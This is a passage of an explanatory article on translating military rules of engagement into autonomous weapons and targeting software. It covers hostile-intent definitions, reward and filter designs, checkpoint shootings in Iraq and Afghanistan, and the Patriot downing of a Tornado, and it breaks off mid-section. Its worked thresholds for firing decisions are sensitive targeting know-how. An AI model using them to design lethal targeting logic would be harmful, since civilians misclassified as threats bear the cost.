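# Encoding rules of engagement and targeting limits in autonomous weapons

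## What rules of engagement say and what a targeting policy is

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that tell armed forces when, where, how and against whom they may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them, for invasions and counter-insurgency as well as for peacekeeping, evacuations and disaster relief. They were written for people, such as a ship's captain, a pilot or a soldier at a checkpoint. Armed forces now also use machines that pick out targets, and some of these can attack the targets too. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Someone has to put the ROE into a form that such a system can follow, and then check whether it follows them.

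Three concerns shape any set of ROE, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*: national policy, the conditions of the particular operation, and international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. A government that sends troops to fight insurgents among civilians may restrict where they can use certain munitions or how long they can hold a suspect. The same government, at war with a rival army, may let fairly junior commanders use heavy weapons without asking first. IHL is the same in both cases. ROE "must always be in accordance with the laws of war", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), so they can add restrictions to those in IHL but cannot permit anything it prohibits.

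Military lawyers from four countries wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) as a model set of rules for any nation to borrow. It gives the example of a commander who forbids every attack with foreseeable harm to civilians, although IHL would allow some of them. A soldier under that order could break the ROE without breaking the law. Drafting such orders takes more than copying out treaties. Carswell, a former military lawyer and Red Cross delegate, writes in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that the law "is not easily translated" into guidance for operations.

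### From standing rules to a pocket card

The United States has one permanent set of rules, the Standing Rules of Engagement, contained in an instruction of June 2005. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes that instruction as the backbone of US practice. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy in response to a freedom-of-information request. The Standing Rules cover self-defence everywhere outside US territory and set the procedure for commanders to add rules for a particular operation. These additions are called supplemental measures. Some permit actions that need approval from the Secretary of Defense, and others let commanders at any level limit the use of force.

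The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US Army lawyers, shows how commanders add to rules of engagement as they pass them down. In its example, the Secretary of Defense approves measures for a regional command, whose commander adds some and passes the set to a task force commander. The task force commander finds no restriction on artillery fire at targets that nobody can observe, so he adds one before sending the rules on. Commanders may tighten the rules in this way, and must report it to the Secretary, but they need permission from above to loosen them. One authority quoted in Just Security counted as many as nine levels of such additions.

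At the lowest level, a squad receives the rules of engagement on a card. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises drafters to use common words, put one idea in each sentence and avoid qualifications where they can. A card typically lists the forces declared hostile, the people and property that soldiers may protect with deadly force, and the rules on detention. When the rules change, lawyers can print new cards in another colour and destroy the old ones. Soldiers aren't expected to read the card under fire, so squads rehearse. At a mock checkpoint, role players may start with verbal abuse, go on to spitting, and finish with a knife or a gun. When deciding whether to fire, a soldier therefore relies on a few lines of text and a habit formed in training. This leaves room for practice drift, the gap that opens between a rule as written and the rule as people apply it.

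### The terms that decide whether to shoot

The US rules permit US forces to shoot in self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Using force to obstruct the mission is also a hostile act, and threatening to do so is hostile intent. Whether an attack is imminent depends on all the facts known at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A soldier may therefore act before an attack begins, and how long before is left to his judgement.

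The parts of the Standing Rules on sea and air operations leave the signs of hostile intent to judgement. Both contain the sentence "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Cole and colleagues give examples with the same caution, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range, pointing a targeting laser at a ship or ignoring a warning. They require both capability and intention. A sensor can measure range, but intention has to be inferred, so they advise provoking some evidence first by calling out, signalling or changing course to see whether the other party follows.

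Allies do not all share these definitions. Gaston (2017) found that most European states base self-defence on domestic law and interpret it more narrowly than the United States does, and that in Afghanistan, policy often ruled out the hostile-intent rules that might have compensated for this. Software built to the American definition would not necessarily suit a European army in the same coalition.

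Once an authorised official declares a force hostile, US forces may attack its members on sight, without a hostile act or hostile intent. The exceptions are members who are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. For a machine, recognising a particular army's tank is a classification task, whereas judging hostile intent requires predicting what somebody is about to do.

Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that a target is lawful. In US usage, the standard is "reasonable certainty", which has no numerical value. The Sanremo rules instead let a commander specify the evidence needed, either by requiring that someone see the target or by requiring a set number of sources from a list that includes thermal imaging, radio identification signals and flight path.

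Proportionality has two meanings, and the Standing Rules warn against confusing them. In self-defence, it means that force should not exceed what a decisive response requires. In IHL, it forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Debates about autonomous weapons mostly concern the IHL rule.

A casualty limit sets the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is barred. Applying the limit requires a method for estimating those deaths, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) issued one for US forces, along with a procedure for no-strike lists. A strike that stays under the limit is not necessarily proportionate. Two expected deaths may be excessive if the target is a parked motorcycle, even though twenty might be lawful if it is a headquarters.

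Cole and colleagues bring most of these terms together in an eleven-step targeting checklist. Nearly all the steps are yes-or-no questions, with "DO NOT ATTACK" beside any answer that rules out an attack. The checklist looks almost like a program, but each question contains a predicate, a condition that somebody must judge true or false. Some predicates are simple to look up, such as whether the target is on a no-strike list. Others cannot be looked up, such as whether the attack offers a definite military advantage or whether the planner has taken all feasible precautions. The last step permits the attack but still requires the attacker to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change.

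### What makes a rule permissive

How permissive rules of engagement are depends partly on what they allow by default. The US Standing Rules are "designed to be permissive in nature", so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has reserved or restricted it. Under the Sanremo model, a commander has no authority beyond self-defence unless the rules grant it. An officer who finds a gap in the rules can radio headquarters, but a program needs a default for the gap, and whoever writes it chooses between the two systems, perhaps without knowing it.

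The content of a rule can loosen too. A hypothetical rule might let troops attack armed fighters of a named group if they are at least 90 per cent certain of the identification and expect no more than one civilian death. Real ROE rarely state certainty as a percentage, but software generally needs a threshold. As a condition in software, the rule permits fire only if p ≥ 0.9, the target belongs to class C, and n ≤ 1, where p is the estimated probability that the identification is right, C is the group's armed fighters, and n is the expected number of civilian deaths.

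| What changes | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of certainty | p ≥ 0.9 | p ≥ 0.7 | If the estimates are sound, up to three in ten of the people targeted may be the wrong ones, against one in ten before |
| Class of targets | Armed fighters | Armed fighters, lookouts and couriers | More people become targets, although nobody is any less certain who they are |
| Casualty limit | n ≤ 1 | n ≤ 10 | Strikes on occupied houses that the old rule barred can go ahead |

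IHL still constrains all three. Lookouts and couriers, for instance, are lawful targets only if they are fighters or take a direct part in hostilities. The changes also interact. Lowering the standard of certainty can raise the number of civilians killed even when every strike stays within the casualty limit, because the limit covers only bystanders, and a civilian whom the system mistakes for a fighter is counted as the target.

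Governments do make such changes. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the United States had widened the range of people its forces could target, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly called the story "Correct".

### Where a rule can enter a targeting policy

In machine learning, a "policy" is the function that connects what a system senses to what it does. A targeting policy takes in camera images, radar tracks or intercepted signals and outputs an action: hold, track, warn, recommend or fire. Engineers can write the function by hand or let a system learn it, and a rule can enter in four places. A simple order never to fire on an unarmed person shows how these places differ.

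A programmer can write an order not to shoot unarmed people as a condition: if the person is not armed, hold fire. Anyone can read that condition, and a lawyer can compare it with the original order. But the program still has to judge whether the person is armed, usually with a learned image classifier. Even if the condition is written correctly, the system may kill a man carrying a shovel because the classifier mistook it for a weapon.

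Training examples convey the order less directly. In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce recorded human decisions. If the people in the recordings did not fire on unarmed people, the policy will probably tend not to either, though it also learns from any cases in which they did. No line of code contains the rule, so the only way to check whether the system follows it is to test it on many cases.

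In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward, and a prohibition becomes a penalty. Suppose that hitting an armed fighter scores 1 point, hitting an unarmed person loses 5, and holding fire scores 0. If q is the probability that the person is unarmed, firing scores (1 − q) − 5q, or 1 − 6q, on average. This is better than holding fire whenever q is below one sixth. Choosing a penalty of 5 therefore also sets how certain the system must be that a person is armed before it fires, which here is about 83 per cent.

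The last place is outside the policy, in a runtime filter, which is a separate component that blocks or alters any proposed action that breaks a stated constraint. For example, it might block "fire" until it has confirmed a weapon. Engineers can test or replace the filter without retraining anything else. But it depends on its inputs, so a filter that uses the same camera and classifier as the policy will make the same mistake about the shovel.

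### Weapons that fire and software that recommends

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon into four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), any of which may run without a person. For instance, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. Decision-support software has no trigger, and only lists or ranks targets for people, who then decide. Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) gives examples of both autonomous weapons and decision-support software. The American LRASM anti-ship missile can reportedly select and engage targets by itself, while Israel's Lavender and Gospel support targeting decisions.

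In principle, an autonomous weapon has to satisfy the ROE through its design and the limits its users set, while an officer who reads a recommendation remains personally bound by the ROE. In practice, much depends on how carefully the officer reviews the recommendation. A US delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh quote, observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". In that case, the software's threshold effectively determines which strikes are approved, whatever the ROE require of the officer.

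### Proposals to write ROE for machines

Vestner proposes using ROE to regulate military AI. ROE already combine law, policy and military needs, they can be specific to one use, and commanders can change them during an operation. They could confine a system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, and specify whether a person controls it directly, shares control or only supervises. They could also set time checks, name targets the system must not engage, and state when an operator must consult a superior or a lawyer.

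Most of these measures bind the people around the machine, and armies could adopt them without solving any software problem. The argument from flexibility is weaker for the machine itself. A new order can change a soldier's instructions or a hand-written threshold within hours, but a policy that learned from the old practice may need new data, training and tests.

In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that the classic concept of rules of engagement (ROE) can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually need to move "from operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE". Existing rules regulate a weapon's use and effects and leave its handling to the crew. For example, an order may ban unobserved artillery fire, but it does not explain how to aim. With an autonomous weapon, handling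 includes the choice of target, so this division no longer holds. Model rules offer a starting point because they contain blanks for ranges, areas and weapon types, which a drafter fills in for each mission much as an engineer sets parameters. Marcinko, in *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, asks whether rules written around situations can fit automated decisions at all.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

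Outsiders can seldom check this against real orders. Armed forces generally classify the ROE for actual operations at the same level as the operation plan, because an enemy who knew what counted as hostile intent could stop just short of it. The copy of the Standing Rules that the Department of Defense released includes the sentence introducing the signs of hostile intent in an aircraft, but not the list of signs itself, which a programmer would need.

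Firlej and Taeihagh, who worked only from public documents, acknowledge that classified ROE may contain more about what human operators must do. Researchers can compare a system's behaviour with IHL or with the unclassified definitions, but rarely with the order in force at the time. They rely instead on official investigations, interviews, leaks and manufacturers' descriptions, all of which are biased in some way. Investigations tend to follow disasters. Reports that an army raised its casualty limit may come from anonymous officers who objected to the change, while the company that sold a system may be the source for the claim that it obeyed its ROE.

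## How squads applied the rules in Iraq and Afghanistan

Interviews, investigations and leaked logs from Iraq and Afghanistan make it possible to compare the public US definition of hostile intent with what soldiers did. Some small units shot drivers and farmers who threatened nobody, while others held their fire when the rules would have let them shoot.

### Reading hostile intent

The Standing Rules give soldiers almost no signs for recognising an imminent threat. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a report by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, draws on about 50 interviews with serving personnel, veterans of both wars, journalists and other experts. A Marine lawyer said, "You know it when you see it." An Army sergeant said the rule depended on whether you felt that you, your men or your equipment were in danger.

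That feeling depended on where a unit was and what had recently happened to it. In many parts of Iraq, armed locals patrolled their own streets and US troops did not consider them hostile. Sergeant Graham Phillips told the clinic that the threshold for hostile intent "went way down" after an uprising in the Baghdad district of Sadr City in March 2008. Captain Bob Hodges, an Army lawyer, said units that came under fire every day also began to find more things suspicious.

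Some units in effect added rules of their own, although the written rule stayed the same. An infantry officer said that in Iraq in 2006, his men treated digging at night as sufficient reason to engage, because insurgents planted bombs in the dark. Iraqi farmers also dug at night, because the days were too hot. Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine lawyer whom the clinic quotes, blames the broad definition of "imminent" for part of this. In his view, it encouraged soldiers to judge whether a person looked like the enemy, when they should have judged his actions.

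### Escalation of force

At checkpoints and around convoys, troops used escalation of force, a series of warnings that can end in lethal fire, to test a driver's intentions before shooting. Soldiers learned it as the "5 Ss". In an early version, they had to shout, show a weapon, shove, fire a warning shot and then shoot to kill. A later version dropped the shove and the warning shot, and added a dazzling light and a split-second reassessment. These changes shifted the focus from how much force to use against a threat to whether there was one.

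Even the second version relied on several assumptions. An Army lawyer told the clinic that troops would presume a driver who kept speeding had seen the shot, knew the rules and was breaking them on purpose. Other interviewees described drivers who had lost their brakes, were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, had the radio on or weren't wearing the glasses they needed. One officer thought that nine times out of ten, people who came too close just weren't paying attention. Human Rights Watch's *Iraqi Civilians Fall Victim to Hair Triggers* (2003) describes soldiers killing a man and three of his children after he drove up in the dark to an Army checkpoint with no warning signs or lights.

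For almost three years, nobody kept a reliable count of such shootings in Iraq. The US-led command began counting in early 2006 and recorded more than 600 incidents in eight weeks, according to Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006). About 5 per cent caused a death and 11 per cent an injury. Military logs that WikiLeaks later published suggest that official totals were too low. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) counted 681 civilian deaths in the logs. For one twelve-month period, the army acknowledged 429 civilians killed or wounded, while the logs recorded 567, according to Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*. Both figures rely on soldiers' reports of their own actions.

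Investigators seldom concluded that the soldiers had broken the rules. At the worst point in Iraq, coalition troops at checkpoints killed or wounded an average of one civilian a day, according to Gregory's *Dangerous feelings* (2019). His study of 154 declassified incident reports includes people who died after swaying into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact or walking erratically (summarised in Inkstick's *How feelings make military checkpoints more dangerous*). In more than three-quarters of the incidents, investigators found that the soldiers had followed the rules on hostile intent and self-defence. In 2005, a US spokesman said he knew of no soldier disciplined for shooting a civilian at a checkpoint or in traffic (Los Angeles Times, *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*).

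When a rule depends on what the soldier perceived, a soldier who makes an honest mistake has usually still complied with it. An army that looks only for breaches will therefore miss much of the drift. An engineer who trained a machine on decisions labeled good or bad according to the investigators' verdicts would have the same problem.

### Haditha and the 2006 ethics survey

On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb killed a Marine in Haditha, a town in western Iraq, and over the next few hours members of his squad killed 24 Iraqis, including women and children. They shot five men who had been in a car, then went through nearby houses with grenades and rifles. The Marines issued a press statement attributing 15 civilian deaths to the bomb, and a full investigation began only after a journalist questioned that account.

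The squad leader, Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, maintained that his men had believed the houses were hostile and had cleared them as the rules allowed. He also admitted telling them to shoot first and ask questions later, which meant they did not have to positively identify the people inside. Prosecutors charged eight Marines, dropped six of the cases and lost one. In 2012 Wuterich pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty and served no prison time. Because no court convicted anyone of the killings, people still disagree about how far the squad believed it was following the rules. A squad leader can override the written rule with a one-sentence order, and he is usually the person his soldiers ask what the rule means.

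A military survey the following year gives some idea of how common the underlying attitudes were. The Mental Health Advisory Team, which had studied the well-being of deployed troops since 2003, questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. Its anonymous questionnaire covered battlefield ethics for the first time. According to *DOD survey shows ethical struggle in war* (2007), fewer than half of those polled would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a fellow service member. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by needlessly damaging property or hitting someone.

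The survey recorded attitudes and admissions, so it cannot show how often troops broke the rules of engagement. Soldiers may hide what they did even on an anonymous form, or sound harsher on paper than they are on patrol. This was the first survey to ask about ethics, so it had no earlier figures for comparison. An official quoted in the US Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* took the answers on torture as a credit to military leadership, because troops were "not acting on those thoughts", but the survey could not verify that. It does give a reason to distrust incident records, since many of the people who might have reported a bad shooting said they would keep quiet.

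### The girl with the goats

In 2004, a US Army Ranger sniper team hid on a mountain on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border to watch for Taliban fighters. Paul Scharre, who later worked on the US military's guidelines for autonomous weapons, was on the team and describes the mission in his book *Army of None*. A farmer saw them early in the morning, according to Freethink, and they prepared for an attack. A girl of five or six then came out of the village with two goats. Drone Wars UK's *Book review* recounts that she walked around the team's position, looking towards them often, and the soldiers realised she was reporting their location by radio. After she left, fighters arrived and the team fought them. When the soldiers later discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her.

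Scharre argues that international humanitarian law would have allowed the soldiers to shoot the girl. The law sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities, so whether someone is a lawful target depends on conduct. Scouting for an attacking force counts as taking part, which made her a lawful target. He concludes that a machine designed to obey the law would have shot her, although every soldier there knew it would be wrong.

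The last step of the argument is the weakest. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a machine that held its fire would also have obeyed the law. Its designers could forbid it to fire on children, much as a commander can issue ROE that are narrower than the law. Scharre's example works better as a warning against treating the law as a complete specification. The Rangers had no rule about child scouts and did not need one, but a programmer would have to anticipate that case and many others like it. The programmer would also have to decide how the machine should estimate age and what it should do once an armed group noticed the exemption and sent more children.

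Shooting her would also have been less clearly lawful than Scharre suggests. She was not strictly an "enemy combatant", the term Stanford News (2019) uses for her. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities is still a civilian and loses protection from attack only while she does so. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, IHL requires troops to presume that she is. Lawyers also disagree about whether troops who could safely capture such a person may kill her instead.

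To shoot the girl for scouting, an autonomous weapon would have had to infer that her herding was a pretense and connect it with the radio. A simpler system would have detected an unarmed small child and held its fire, which would have been the right result without any moral judgement. The example is also one participant's account of a team that had time to watch and talk, and that survived the attack that followed. People might tell the story differently if several Rangers had died.

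Other soldiers showed restraint with far less time. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a US Department of Defense study of civilian deaths in Afghanistan, describes a car that came out of a side street in Kandahar straight at a coalition convoy. The soldiers saw that the driver was arguing with his wife. One shouted "brace for impact!" and they let the car hit them, though the rules would probably have excused a shot.

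### The 2009 tactical directive

In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal tried to make this sort of restraint standard across the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition he commanded in Afghanistan. He issued a tactical directive, which explains how a commander wants troops to use force within their ROE. He told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" close air support against houses and other places where civilians were likely to die, as the US Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* reported. They also had to weigh a strike's immediate military advantage against the long-term harm of civilian casualties, according to the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. Troops kept the right to defend themselves if they had no other option.

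The United Nations counted the civilians killed by US, allied and Afghan government forces, and the Harvard clinic compiled the figures:

| Year | All civilian deaths | Air strikes | Searches and night raids | Escalation of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | no figure | 41 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 98 | 36 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 80 | 45 |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 | 63 | 38 |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 | 54 | 14 |
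| 2013 | 341 | 118 | 37 | 31 |

Deaths from air strikes fell by about a third in 2009 and by half in 2010. A NATO spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that troops were calling for close air support much less often. Annual totals cannot show how much of the decline the directive caused, because other things also changed, including later directives on night raids. Analysts for the US Department of Defense compared shorter periods and found about twice as many air incidents with civilian casualties per quarter in the first half of 2009 as in the following year, but cautioned that the timing did not prove causation.

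The same analysts found that the total number of civilians killed or wounded by coalition forces stayed roughly constant through 2009 and the first half of 2010, and fell only when adjusted for the growing number of troops and operations. Casualties from escalation of force rose, and in early 2010 they became the largest category. Officers in southern Afghanistan blamed a separate ban on warning shots, which was intended to restrain soldiers but left them with fewer steps to try before lethal fire.

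Most of the directive's wording repeated ISAF directives from 2008. The analysts attributed the change in behaviour to McChrystal, who raised the subject constantly and questioned commanders about it. Soldiers behaved differently under nearly the same text because they could tell that their general now meant it. This is a problem for encoding rules of engagement, because software that followed only the text would have behaved much the same under the old and new directives.

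Many soldiers resented the directive. According to RFE/RL, they complained that they couldn't call in air strikes on buildings where they suspected Taliban were hiding, or fire on militant positions until someone fired at them. Some of the restrictions they objected to were not in the document. Mid-level commanders had issued "clarifications" that troops found stricter than the original, and others had misunderstood it. During a battle at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops under fire believed that the directive had denied them air support. The directive specifically allowed force in such circumstances, and investigators blamed a breakdown in communications at a higher headquarters.

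General David Petraeus, who took over in 2010, kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinates from making his guidance more restrictive without his approval, as ISAF announced. Commanders can normally tighten the rules they receive, and Petraeus evidently thought they had done so too often.

### A car 100 metres away

A car approaching a checkpoint at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in six seconds. Soldiers who go through all five steps of the escalation procedure in that time have an average of 1.2 seconds per step.

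The driver has less time than the soldiers do. If he takes one second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, he needs about 37 metres to stop, so he must notice the signal within about 3.8 seconds to stop at the checkpoint. If the soldiers have a fixed rule to fire at any car that comes within 50 metres, because a bomb at that distance could kill them, he must notice it within 0.8 seconds to stop outside that line. A driver with perfect brakes and no hostile intent could easily fail. These distances are realistic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in the logs that a Marine in Ramadi fired at a speeding car about 100 metres away in June 2005, after hand signals had failed. He killed seven people, including two children who had been on the floor of the car.

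The advantages of a fixed distance are that a machine can measure it, soldiers can't extend it after a bad week, and the army can paint it on the road and tell people about it. In Afghanistan, warnings to drivers varied between units. Canadian troops asked some Afghans about a green laser they planned to use for stopping cars, and the Afghans were confused because green means go. The US Department of Defense study recommended standard signals, modeled on the 1968 convention on road signs. But even when a line is well known, a squad looks at other cues to judge why a driver has crossed it.

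| Cue | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Several people in the car | Suicide car bombers have usually driven alone | Passengers may be out of sight, and attackers can add some |
| Children | They suggest a family trip | Soldiers may not see them at 100 metres |
| A frightened driver | Hardly at all | People are often frightened of soldiers with rifles |
| Acceleration after a warning shot | It fits an attack | Drivers may take the shot for an ambush and try to escape |
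| No braking | It fits an attack | Failed brakes look the same |
| A bombing the day before | It makes another attack more likely | Nearly all drivers are still harmless |

A cue is useful if it is much more or much less common among attackers than among harmless drivers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.5 per cent of cars that fail to slow down normally carry a bomb, but that the proportion is 2 per cent on the day after a bombing. If 90 per cent of bombers look frightened that day but so do 80 per cent of other drivers, seeing a frightened driver raises the probability of a bomb only to about 2.2 per cent. The number of people in the car is a far more useful cue. If 95 per cent of bombers drive alone but only 40 per cent of other drivers do, the probability is about 5 per cent for a lone driver and about 0.17 per cent for a car with passengers.

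Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second-highest US commander in Iraq, told soldiers in 2006 to count heads for this reason. He also standardised procedures and made warning shots a last resort. Deaths and injuries from escalation of force fell from 480 in the second half of 2005 to 200 in the first half of 2006, according to figures cited by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. The leaked logs are a reason to treat official counts with caution. Head-counting is a simple rule, and a camera might apply it better than a tired gunner. Chiarelli recognised the limits of advice from headquarters. The week before he spoke to reporters, a gunner near Fallujah had correctly fired on a car full of explosives, and hesitation would have led to many deaths.

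A recent bombing is the hardest cue to use well. It is a good reason to be more alert, but it also makes soldiers more afraid, and fear can change how they see every other cue. Some squad leaders corrected for this by warning their men about recent attacks, and others by telling them to think twice before firing because there had been no bombing for six months. A rule based on a fixed distance does not make these adjustments.

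### Would a machine do better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed software to check a weapon's decisions before it fires, argues that a machine need not fire to save itself. If the lone driver in the earlier example has a bomb with probability p, and the bomb would kill four soldiers, then firing kills 1 − p innocent people on average and holding fire leads to 4p soldiers' deaths. If every life counts equally, firing is better only when p is above 20 per cent, and in the example it is about 5 per cent. Soldiers who value their own lives above a stranger's will fire at a lower probability. But if a robot stands at the checkpoint alone, the bomb threatens no soldiers, and shooting the driver saves nobody, whatever the value of p.

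Most checkpoints, however, protect something. If there are soldiers or a market behind the robot, the four lives are at stake again. The US definition of hostile intent also covers threats to designated property, so a commander could authorise an expensive machine to defend itself. The benefit comes from moving people out of danger, which does not require autonomy. A soldier operating a gun remotely from a safe distance does not need to fire to save himself either. Barriers provide some of the same benefit more cheaply. In 2006, Colonel Brian Jones, a brigade commander in Iraq, asked for sawhorses, cones, signs and spike mats to block the road well ahead of his vehicles.

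Arkin's supporters can also point out that a machine would not want revenge for a dead comrade, which may have motivated the Marines at Haditha. It would measure speed and distance accurately and apply the same threshold at the end of a long tour as at the beginning. It would also keep a record, which matters because many soldiers say they would not report a comrade.

The opposing case is that a machine would be worst at what troops already found hardest, judging hostile intent. Soldiers misjudged it because the outward signs were ambiguous, and a vehicle with failed brakes can look like an attack even to a better sensor. Soldiers improved by living in a place, where they learned which farmers irrigated at night and noticed when children were not playing football in their usual spot. An Army lawyer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that a helicopter pilot might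 think a man digging a ditch was planting a bomb, when troops on the ground would recognise what he was doing. A machine with good cameras and no local knowledge might make similar mistakes. If it learned by copying human decisions, it could also reproduce the drift in them, including shootings that investigators had approved. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can weigh such cues at a simulated checkpoint.

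This evidence best supports using machines to measure, warn and stand in front of soldiers, and least supports using them to decide what a driver intends. One squad's mistaken belief about men who dig at night may stay within its district, but the same error in software would appear at every checkpoint that used it. A correction could reach those checkpoints just as quickly, but only if someone had recognised the shootings as mistakes.

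## Rules set in advance in air defence with Aegis and Patriot

A warship's crew may have to deal with several missiles in less than a minute, so for decades navies and armies have let software apply rules that people wrote beforehand. These rules are conditions on radar data and involve no machine learning. The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while applying such rules. The inquiries show how a written condition, a sensor reading and a human decision can all fail within the same minute.

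### How an Aegis crew sets its rules

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a single automated system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. According to NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining Navy ships, Aegis goes from detecting a threat to firing at it in seconds.

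A ship's defence has to be fast because the ship may detect a missile very late. A missile flying just above the sea might come over the horizon only 25 km away. It would arrive in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. If ten of the faster missiles arrived together, an officer who considered them one by one would have less than three seconds for each.

Crews prepare for this by writing "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. The "if" part sets conditions on a track, the system's record of one moving object. The "then" part gives the track a label, such as "assumed hostile", or starts an engagement. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, describes the manual insertion of doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The real values are secret, but an invented statement might tell the system to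 engage any track that meets five conditions:

- its speed is above 600 knots
- its height is below 1,000 feet
- its course is towards the ship
- its range is under 20 nautical miles
- nothing identifies it as friendly

The same specification lists manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. Broadly, in semi-automatic mode the system chooses a weapon and prepares the shot, but a person must approve it. In automatic mode the system fires at any track that meets an active statement unless somebody stops it. The crew therefore makes most of its decisions before the threat appears, when it writes the conditions and chooses whether to switch them on.

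Crews can also leave a weapon in automatic mode and block it from firing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, recorded that one of the close-in guns on the cruiser USS Vincennes was set this way when the ship shot down an airliner. His team also examined which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled, but the public version of his report has nothing under the heading for combat systems doctrine.

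### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot, a ground-based missile system, was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A battery could therefore fire at an aircraft it would normally have left alone if the software labelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

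The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry into the loss of a Tornado on the night of 22 March. The aircraft was the second of a pair and was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio query and waits for an aircraft's transponder to answer. They received no answer and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board.

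The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Board. FlightGlobal reported that they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, a day after the same unit had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the interceptor's flight.

The exact thresholds are not public, but the Board and The Cove name enough of the inputs to reconstruct the rule in outline. The software classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if it met conditions like these:

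| Condition | How the Tornado met it |
|---|---|
| Its speed is within the range for such missiles | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, so the range was wide enough to include a jet |
| Its height and angle of descent fit a missile diving at a radar | The pilot had begun descending to his base |
| Its course is towards the battery | The published route home did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
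| It does not answer an IFF query | Its transponder had a fault |

The self-defence rule then permitted the crew to fire at anything with that label. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules of engagement (ROE). The RAF Board agreed that the crew had complied with the ROE but listed the ROE among the causes, because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

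### A broad criterion, a silent transponder and a trusting crew

The classification criteria were too permissive for the war in which the Army used them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have excluded the Tornado even with a dead transponder, but they might also have missed a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly. Criteria that cover every missile in the world help protect the battery, but they endanger friendly aircraft when thousands of jets are flying home over it.

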